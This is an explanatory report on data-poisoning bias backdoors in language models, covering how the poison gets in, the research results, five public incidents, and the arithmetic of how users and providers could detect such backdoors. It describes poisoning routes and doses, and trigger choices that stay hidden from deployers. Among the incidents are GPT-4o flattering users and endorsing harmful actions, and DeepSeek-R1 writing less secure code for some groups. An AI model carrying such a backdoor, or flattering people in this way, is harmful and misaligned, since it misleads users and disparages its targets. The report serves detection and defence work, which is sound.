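# Finding data-poisoning backdoors in deployed AI models: user reports and provider testing

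## What is a bias backdoor, and who could notice it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on example answers (fine-tuning) and on people's ratings of answers. No one reads more than a small fraction of this material. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen examples in it to change what the model learns. It can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model learns from the poisoned examples and that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a word, phrase, writing style, name or topic. A *bias backdoor* produces slanted content, such as hostility towards a person or favouritism towards a product.

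The *provider* is the organisation that runs the model and offers it to users, whether or not it trained the model. The backdoor is hard for the provider to notice because every answer without the trigger looks fine.

### A model that turns hostile at one name

A chatbot with a bias backdoor can answer normally about cooking, tax law and wind power, and treat nearly everyone fairly, but become hostile when a conversation turns to one particular person. It dwells on his failures, assumes bad motives and leaves out what would count in his favour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that do this in order to test ways of detecting them, and chose Elon Musk as the target. In one of their examples, the model explains wind power plainly, but when asked about Tesla's factories it says that the owner repeatedly overpromised and that the factories are symbols of "his erratic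 management style". The trigger is Musk as a subject, so the question about the factories activated it without containing a code phrase or his name.

Two numbers describe any backdoor. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. *Accuracy on clean inputs* measures how well the model does when the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last has to keep accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, because a general drop in performance would prompt the model's owner to investigate.

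Hughes and colleagues tested the hostile models on 60 prompts that named Musk and 100 that did not, and had a second language model grade each answer's sentiment towards him.

| Model | Hostile to him when the prompt concerns him | Hostile to him on other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 92% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 0% |
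| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% |

These are the strongest backdoors the team obtained in each model, so they show what is possible, not what is typical. The grader counted only negativity towards Musk, so a model that had also grown rude about other people would still score near zero in the right-hand column. On four standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of matched models without the poison, so a provider who checked only the average would see nothing wrong. Accuracy on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10%.

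Many triggers in the research literature are much rarer in ordinary use than a famous name. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After the words "Quartz ledger", the poisoned models agreed with the wrong suggestion. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, and a stealthy one leaves accuracy on prompts without the trigger unchanged, at about 88%. Customers won't type "Quartz ledger" by accident, but they often mention Elon Musk, so they could find a backdoor triggered by his name.

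### Three things that look the same from outside

A user who gets a hostile answer sees only the answer, and other causes can produce the same one.

The model may have a general bias, for example against all politicians or all rich people, and the user happened to ask about one of them. A tester can check this by asking the same question about comparable people, because a general bias affects the answers about all of them, while a backdoor affects only the answers about its target. But similar names can sometimes trigger a backdoor too. Hughes and colleagues planted one that made a model stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who compared only US presidents would have mistaken this backdoor for a general fault.

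Comparing answers cannot always show whether a model was poisoned. A model trained on ordinary web text may be biased against a person because many people who write on the web dislike him, and its answers could match those of a poisoned model word for word. Only the training data and its history can show whether someone put the text there to change the model.

A changed system prompt is a different kind of cause. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. One line in it can instruct the model to disparage someone, and the resulting text can be identical to a backdoor's. For a related backdoor that makes the tone of any answer negative, Hughes and colleagues took their negative example answers from an ordinary model whose system prompt gave it a negative persona. The provider,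 unlike the user, can tell the two causes apart by removing the prompt and asking again. A backdoor would remain, because it is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a slanted page can produce a slanted reply from a clean model. Repeating the question with search switched off can test for this, but it can also hide a backdoor. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that someone could embed a trigger in web pages so that models malfunction when they retrieve those pages. The fault would then disappear with search off, even though it is in the model's weights. A better check is to give the same page to an unrelated model. Slanted text should bias both models' replies, while a trigger should affect only the poisoned model.

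### The 250-document study

The best-known result on poisoning comes from a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an implausible amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

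They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so the largest got over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Including repeated runs and extra runs with half or double the clean text, they trained 72 models. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was producing gibberish.

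To test for the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 with the trigger already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor in any model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

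The pattern also held, to some extent, for backdoors that did something other than produce gibberish. In separate runs, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

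None of these behaviours is a bias, which would be harder for users to notice. A user who receives a page of random characters knows that something has broken, but may take a harsh paragraph about a businessman for a fair opinion. The count of 250 documents may not carry over to biases. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Their figure therefore applies to simple, conspicuous behaviours in models that had not yet been turned into assistants, and is not an estimate of how many documents it would take to make a commercial chatbot hostile to someone.

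### How poison gets in

The public web is the route that needs the least access. Anyone can publish a page, and many sites let strangers add comments to theirs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the documents that carried them passed the usual filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of crawled documents could carry a planted comment into training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents (0.067%) in the open training set they used for comparison.

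The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether a slant planted this way lasts. The team trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models gave the favourable completion a higher probability. At the highest dose, 0.1% of training tokens, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) moved 19.0 percentage points towards the favoured company. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced that shift to 2.6 points.

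The lowest dose was 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly 520,000 for this model, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents. It produced a slant of 11.2 points before clean fine-tuning. Afterwards the slant was 2.3 points, which could be noise. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but a similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in one and left hardly any bias in the other once the model had been fine-tuned into an assistant.

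Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from pretraining survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The models behaved normally on clean inputs, but the backdoor produced a fixed string of text rather than a slanted opinion.

Fine-tuning data is harder to reach but probably a more effective place to plant a bias. Developers often get this data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied how practical this is much less. They cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative, which is similar to the hostile chatbot's behavior. The models in *ToxScreen* also became hostile through fine-tuning, but poisoned examples usually made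 up a tenth of their fine-tuning data, a share that an outsider would struggle to reach.

Researchers have also planted backdoors by corrupting human feedback, the ratings that developers use to train a model towards answers people prefer. Finally, a provider can acquire a backdoor by downloading a model that someone else has trained, in which case it has the weights but may never see the training data.

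Even a provider that holds all the training data cannot tell by reading it whether a model will learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes small sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a model a backdoor on their own, but did so reliably when the training set also contained clean examples of the same task and format. The paper suggests, based on a toy model, that the clean examples let the model identify the trigger as the feature that goes with the odd behaviour. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what the whole set will teach.

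### Who sees what

If inspecting the data doesn't reveal a backdoor, someone has to notice it in the model's behaviour. Researchers long judged backdoors by attack success rate and clean accuracy alone. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither number measures whether anyone would notice the backdoor, and that an attacker must hide it from both "system deployers", who run the model, and "system users", who type into it.

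A backdoor that is hidden from users can be easier for the deployer to find, and vice versa. A rare word used as a trigger makes a sentence look odd, so a deployer can catch it with an automatic check for improbable words before the text reaches the model. An ordinary sentence passes that check, but users write similar sentences, and in the team's experiments everyday fragments of a trigger sentence often set off the backdoor.

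Yang and colleagues worked with classifiers, programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative or flag toxic comments. When a classifier labels praise as a complaint, the user can see the mistake. The hostile chatbot fits their scheme less neatly. Its trigger is a famous name, which passes any check for odd words, so the backdoor is well hidden from the deployer. Users set it off every day but may not recognise it, because a harsh opinion isn't necessarily a malfunction.

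A single user sees one conversation, without the system prompt or the weights, and will seldom ask the same question about someone else to check whether the tone changes. As a group, though, users bring up names and topics that test designers did not think to include. The person the model disparages may also use it, and has an unusually good reason to read its answers closely.

The provider has far more to work with: the weights, the system prompt, the record of what the model retrieved, the complaints of all users together, and the training data if it did the training. Hughes and colleagues argue that a realistic auditor should count on less than this, even inside a leading AI company. An attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, there may be no trusted clean copy of the model to compare, and the auditor cannot be sure that the model has a backdoor. She does have access to the weights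 and an idea of which behaviour would worry her. For the hostile chatbot, she would still lack the essential piece of information, the target's name. The team describes this backdoor as invisible to any defender who does not already suspect the target.

Outside testers include academics, journalists and hired auditors. Most can run only black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. If a model's weights are public, anyone can also run white-box tests, which use the weights or internal activations as well. Some outside testers start with information that the provider lacks. For example, an auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to particular people, one of the cases that Hughes and colleagues have in mind, already has a list of names to test. But a tester who uses the public chat window can't see user complaints or the system prompt, so if the model gives a hostile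 response to one of those names, she cannot tell whether the cause is a backdoor or a recently added instruction.

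## How have hidden biases in deployed models come to light so far?

No provider appears to have publicly confirmed that someone planted a bias backdoor in one of its deployed models. A search of news coverage from June to December 2026 found only laboratory research and general overviews of the threat. One overview, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), warns businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, which matches the 250-document experiment. ExecutiveGov's overview for the US defence industry cites the same experiment, and the nearest real-world example it gives is a network of pro-Russian websites.

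This is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because half a year of news is a narrow sample and a provider that found a backdoor might not announce it.

Providers and outside testers have found other hidden faults in deployed models, and five of them are similar enough to a bias backdoor to show who notices when a model's answers go wrong and how long it takes. Nobody has shown that poisoned training data caused any of the five.

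### Faults that could appear in any conversation

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes online complaints that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories.

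OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. OpenAI had run it on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and looking at their ratings and usage. Those users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

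The only warning came from experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against positive numbers and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recognising the problem had taken about three days. (Dai and colleagues date the update to the third week of April and put the whole episode at around a week.)

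OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so users had a huge number of chances to see a fault that could appear in any conversation. OpenAI lists user feedback among several signals it was watching, so it is unclear whether complaints or internal monitoring came first. Dai and colleagues credit the users, because enough of them posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice.

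User feedback also helped cause the fault. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Ratings alone would have made the update look like an improvement, but users' descriptions of their conversations made the problem obvious. Ratings could also mislead a provider about a bias backdoor if the users who encounter it agree with the slant.

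The flattery had no trigger, so it was far easier to find than a backdoor would be. But the tests missed it because nobody had written one for that behaviour, and tests can miss backdoors for the same reason.

A few weeks later Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply about violence against white farmers. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), this went on for a few hours on 14 May.

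The replies stopped that day and many were deleted, but xAI said nothing to reporters for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The public saw the fault within hours but learned the cause only when xAI announced it.

This case differs from a backdoor because the fault was in the prompt, not in the model's weights. A prompt is a short text that a provider can read and restore, and xAI could date the change almost to the minute. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes. Poisoned training data leaves no comparable log entry unless the provider has kept careful records of where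 each document came from.

Grok's behaviour was also easy to spot because it appeared in replies about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. If Grok had given the same response only to people who asked about South Africa, the result would have looked much like a bias backdoor with a topic as its trigger, and users would have had no obviously out-of-place replies to share.

Even after xAI's statement, outsiders had trouble telling one cause from another. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of Holocaust victims, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. The company had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another incident in February. It has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so outsiders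 can more easily check claims that a prompt change was responsible.

### A habit that came from one setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training gave its models a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A single mention is harmless, so the habit was hard to recognise as a fault from any one conversation.

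Users first complained, more generally, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

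The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, goblin mentions were nearly 80 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

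The request for playful language in the Nerdy system prompt explained part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI examined the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to compare answers containing the creature words with answers to the same task without them. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

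This still did not explain why users without the Nerdy personality were seeing goblins. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the personality during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though it had applied the reward only to the Nerdy ones. It also found many examples with the creature words in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's answers had gone back into its training data and reinforced the habit.

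About four months passed between the first clear sighting and the discovery of the cause. GPT-5.5 had begun training by then, so it had the habit too. OpenAI's employees noticed it immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with the creature words.

Nobody planted the goblin behaviour, but it resembled a backdoor because the model learned it in training without the developer's knowledge and showed it much more often under one condition. Unlike a well-made backdoor, it also appeared in other conversations, so many more people had the chance to see it.

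OpenAI had two advantages in its search that it would lack with the hostile chatbot. A program can count the word "goblin", but hostility has no fixed wording, so OpenAI would have to judge the tone of each answer. OpenAI also already recorded which personality each user had selected, so it could sort the answers by personality. To find hostility towards one person, it would have to think of sorting conversations by the people they mention.

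### Worse code for certain customers

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, behaves more like a model with a backdoor than GPT-4o or Grok did. It usually writes competent code, but the code is less secure when the prompt mentions certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company that had no part in building the model, revealed this in November 2025, ten months after the release (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

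Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a few words about the customer to the system prompt, such as that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks and should not have affected the code's security. The team sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second language model then rated each program's security. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

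When the prompt included no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so DeepSeek-R1's ordinary performance would not have made anyone suspicious. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

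Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. With 121 versions tested, chance alone could produce a few differences this large. But CrowdStrike's conclusion does not depend on this one example, because it reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

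A programmer using the model would have little chance of noticing the bias. Mentioning the sensitive subject makes about eight more programs in every hundred vulnerable, and seeing this requires comparing hundreds of programs written with and without it. The flaws are also easy to miss in a single program. When the researchers asked for a whole web application and included several sensitive subjects, the model produced one that appeared to work but let anyone open its administration panel. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

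The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. A user would notice a refusal at once, but insecure code could stay in use for years.

The researchers ran the published model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so the cause must be in the weights, as with a backdoor, and not in a filter in the app. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line taught it to associate certain words with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote, but says it lacks the information to be sure. The size of the effect fits an accident better than a planted backdoor. The backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built worked on more than half of triggered prompts, while this effect changed about eight answers in a hundred.

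CrowdStrike found the effect because it had guessed which subjects to try, and it acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. The details it added to its prompts included Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong because anyone who follows Chinese politics would think of them. If the trigger had been the name of a small company, CrowdStrike would probably have missed it with the same 30,250 prompts.

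### Websites that may be meant for machines

Unlike the four cases so far, the Pravda network shows signs of an outsider trying to influence what models learn. It is a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material, much of it from Russian state media, in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers.

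VIGINUM discovered the network by studying websites, but the evidence about chatbots came from other organisations. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has tested chatbots monthly. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, these tests had documented the chatbots' reliance on Pravda since August 2024. In February 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard followed in March with a larger audit. Sadeghi, who led it, says the chatbots repeated the network's claims in about one of three responses.

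Other researchers dispute that figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to label it as disinformation. In April 2025, the study's team tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 questions, asking each question a total of 32 times across the four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with a warning or a correction.

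The study attributes the chatbots' Pravda links to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. The team argues that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared almost entirely in answers to questions about narrow claims.

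This argument doesn't rule out grooming. If a model had learned false claims about an obscure subject from its training data, it would repeat them only when someone asked about that subject, so false answers to narrow questions are consistent with both explanations. The team also acknowledges that someone can create a data void on purpose, and that its study is too small and preliminary to generalise from confidently.

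The measurements from 2026 vary just as widely. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that named the Russian source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

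These percentages are higher than the 5% from April 2025 partly because GDI asked only about data voids and looked at Kremlin-aligned sites in general, not just Pravda. The latest figure for Pravda itself comes from an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, in which chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

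The same model can also give different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers said it had, others attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and at least one said there was no evidence for it. A user who asked only once might have seen nothing wrong.

Outside testers can also test the wrong model. The British think tank Demos examined how five models handled another Kremlin-linked outlet. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, OpenAI objected that its model in the study was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT.

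None of this shows that Pravda has changed what any model learned. The chatbots in GDI's tests and in the April 2025 study could search the web while they answered, so they may have found the claims there. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, the sites disappeared almost completely, but Claude agreed with the false claim about as often as before (in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). Claude may have learned the claims in training or found them on other sites, but 34 answers are too few to tell.

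While this remains unsettled, the team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, has already removed Pravda's sites from its training data. The team believes nobody had filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way before. It didn't need to test a model or know what might act as a trigger, because VIGINUM and others had already identified the websites.

### Who noticed first

In the five cases, users were among the first to notice faults that came up in ordinary conversation. Outside investigators found the faults that depended on a particular subject, because they already suspected something and searched for it. This is what one would expect, but five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample.

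The public record leaves out cases that nobody has discovered and cases that a provider discovered but kept to itself. Dai and colleagues point out that social media draws more attention to some kinds of faults than others. Sycophancy affected all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts, so posts about it spread. A problem that affects a small group and makes a dull screenshot, such as a chatbot being unfair to one little-known person, may never get that attention.

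Backdoors probably also take longer to find than the known delays suggest, because a list from 2026 cannot include one that was planted in 2025 and takes five years to find. None of the five cases has a trigger as rare as the "Quartz ledger" phrase from Khilar's experiment. Either such backdoors do not exist outside laboratories or nobody has found one, and the list is not enough to tell which.

The frequencies in the table are rough judgements, because neither CrowdStrike nor the audits of Russian propaganda measured how often real users raise these subjects. The events that start and end each delay differ from case to case, so only large differences between the delays are meaningful.

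| Case | Trigger frequency | First observer | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Constant (no trigger) | A few expert testers sensed a problem before release; users then complained publicly | About 3 days from release to recognition |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Near constant for a few hours | People using Grok on X | Hours until the replies stopped; xAI explained the cause the next day |
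| OpenAI's goblins | Common, and concentrated in one personality setting | Users complained about the tone; a safety researcher picked out the words | About 4 months from the first clear sighting to the cause |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Probably rare | CrowdStrike, an outside security company | 10 months from release to publication |
| Pravda network | Rare (questions about obscure claims) | VIGINUM found the websites; NewsGuard documented their use by chatbots | 6 months from VIGINUM's exposure of the sites to the first of NewsGuard's chatbot findings; any effect on training remains unproven |

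## How does the frequency of the trigger affect who finds it?

Simple arithmetic about how often a trigger appears explains much of why users noticed some of the five public faults first, while outside investigators found the others. A rarer trigger slows down user complaints and random testing by the same factor, so it favors neither over the other, but it does favor people who can guess the trigger.

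### Tests and complaints

Suppose a provider tests its model on conversations that resemble a random sample of what its users write. Let *f* be the trigger frequency, the share of these conversations that contain the trigger. Let *s* be the attack success rate. A single random test then shows the behaviour with probability *fs* and misses it with probability 1 − *fs*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test shows the behaviour is therefore

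1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

To be 95% sure of seeing the behaviour, the provider needs enough tests to bring (1 − *fs*)ⁿ down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *fs*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and when *fs* is small the bottom is close to −*fs*, so

*n* ≈ 3 / (*fs*)

If 10,000 random tests turn up nothing, the provider can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 conversations, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. A chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day could still give up to 3,000 biased answers daily.

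Complaints follow a similar formula. If the chatbot has *N* conversations a day, *Nf* of them contain the trigger and *Nfs* get a biased answer. If users complain about a share *r* of biased answers (the reporting rate), the provider can expect *Nfsr* complaints a day.

The table applies both formulas to an invented chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, an attack success rate of 0.9 and one complaint per 1,000 biased answers. These values are illustrative, and the reporting rate in particular is a guess.

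| Trigger frequency | Random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour | Biased answers | Expected complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 330 | 90,000 a day | 90 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,300 | 9,000 a day | 9 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 900 a day | 0.9 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 90 a day | 1 every 11 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.3 million | 9 a day | 1 every 16 weeks |
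| 1 in 10 million | 33 million | 0.9 a day | 1 every 3 years |

The complaint numbers in the last column are averages, and the wait for a first complaint can be much longer than they suggest. At a frequency of 1 in 10 million, there is a 72% chance that nobody complains in the first year, and the provider would have to wait about nine years to be 95% sure of getting a complaint. The provider would probably have replaced the model long before then.

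Each row has ten times as many tests as the row above and a tenth as many complaints, so which method is likely to find the backdoor first does not depend on whether the trigger appears in one conversation in a hundred or one in ten million. With 10 million conversations a day and a reporting rate of 1 in 1,000, user reports are as likely to reveal the backdoor as 10,000 random tests a day (*N* × *r*). If the provider runs more tests than that and recognises every biased answer, it will probably find the behaviour before anyone complains. If it runs fewer, a complaint will probably come first.

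A tester who suspects the right name can put it in every prompt. This makes *f* equal to 1 in her tests, and she then has a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour within two questions. CrowdStrike had this kind of advantage when it tested DeepSeek-R1, although the effect it was looking for was much weaker.

Even a rough guess about the trigger can reduce the number of tests needed, especially when the trigger is rare. A tester who thinks the target is some person or company could ask two questions about each of 100,000 names, for a total of 200,000 tests. If the trigger is a name that appears in 1 in 10 million conversations, this is far fewer than the 33 million tests that random testing would need. If the name appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, random testing needs fewer tests than the list, and it also works when the trigger is not a name.

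The formulas treat *f* as constant, but a person's name can become much more common overnight when they are in the news. They also treat conversations as independent, but the same people keep returning to the same subjects. A small company's name may be very rare across all conversations and still come up every day for its employees, who would have a better chance than most people of noticing a pattern.

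### How rare are real words?

Word frequencies in real chatbot conversations help show which rows of the table are realistic. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The word "python" appeared in 3.9% of exchanges, "inflation" in 0.25%, "penguin" in 0.09% and "isthmus" in 0.004%.

Even "isthmus" appears in about 1 in 25,000 exchanges. If it were the trigger in the invented chatbot, the provider would need about 83,000 random tests and could expect one complaint every three days. Triggers in the bottom rows of the table would have to be much more obscure than a dictionary word. Khilar's "Quartz ledger" and the names of most private individuals would surely be obscure enough.

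These shares only approximate *f*. An exchange is one message and its reply, so the share of whole conversations that contain a word is higher. The counts also include words that appear only in the model's reply, and those words might not set off a backdoor.

A provider could also misjudge a trigger's frequency by testing with artificial conversations. Zhang and colleagues made the same counts in two collections of conversations written largely by language models. The word "proxy" appeared in 0.26% of exchanges in WildChat but in only 0.02% in one of the artificial collections. A provider that tested with conversations like these would encounter the word about a thirteenth as often as its users do, and would need about thirteen times as many tests as it would calculate from the formula.

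### Subtle bias is harder to recognise

The formula for tests gives the chance that a biased answer appears, but the tester also has to recognise it. If she recognises a share *d* of the biased answers she sees, she needs about 3/(*fsd*) tests. The formula for complaints needs no extra term because the reporting rate *r* already depends on whether users notice the bias. Subtle bias lowers both *d* and *r*, and may also come with a lower attack success rate.

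Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) built models with this kind of bias in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, with answers meant to be "subtly more" negative about one topic. They asked 200 questions about the topic and had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of the answers. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden and from 6% to 72% for OpenAI.

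The clean model answered negatively about abortion 10% of the time, and the poisoned model did so 32% of the time. A single negative answer is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A tester would need about 50 answers on abortion from each model to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). If abortion came up in 1 in 10,000 conversations, that would take about 500,000 random tests of each model.

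Yan and colleagues found the bias in the slanted answers hard to identify without consulting outside sources, because the answers sounded convincing. This was their own impression and not a study of users, but unlike ordinary users, they knew what to look for.

The difference was easier to detect with an automated grader. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden 5.3 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's, while its ratings for general questions hardly changed. So subtlety may reduce a provider's chances of finding a backdoor less than it reduces users' chances, if the answers are graded automatically and enough of them concern the target.

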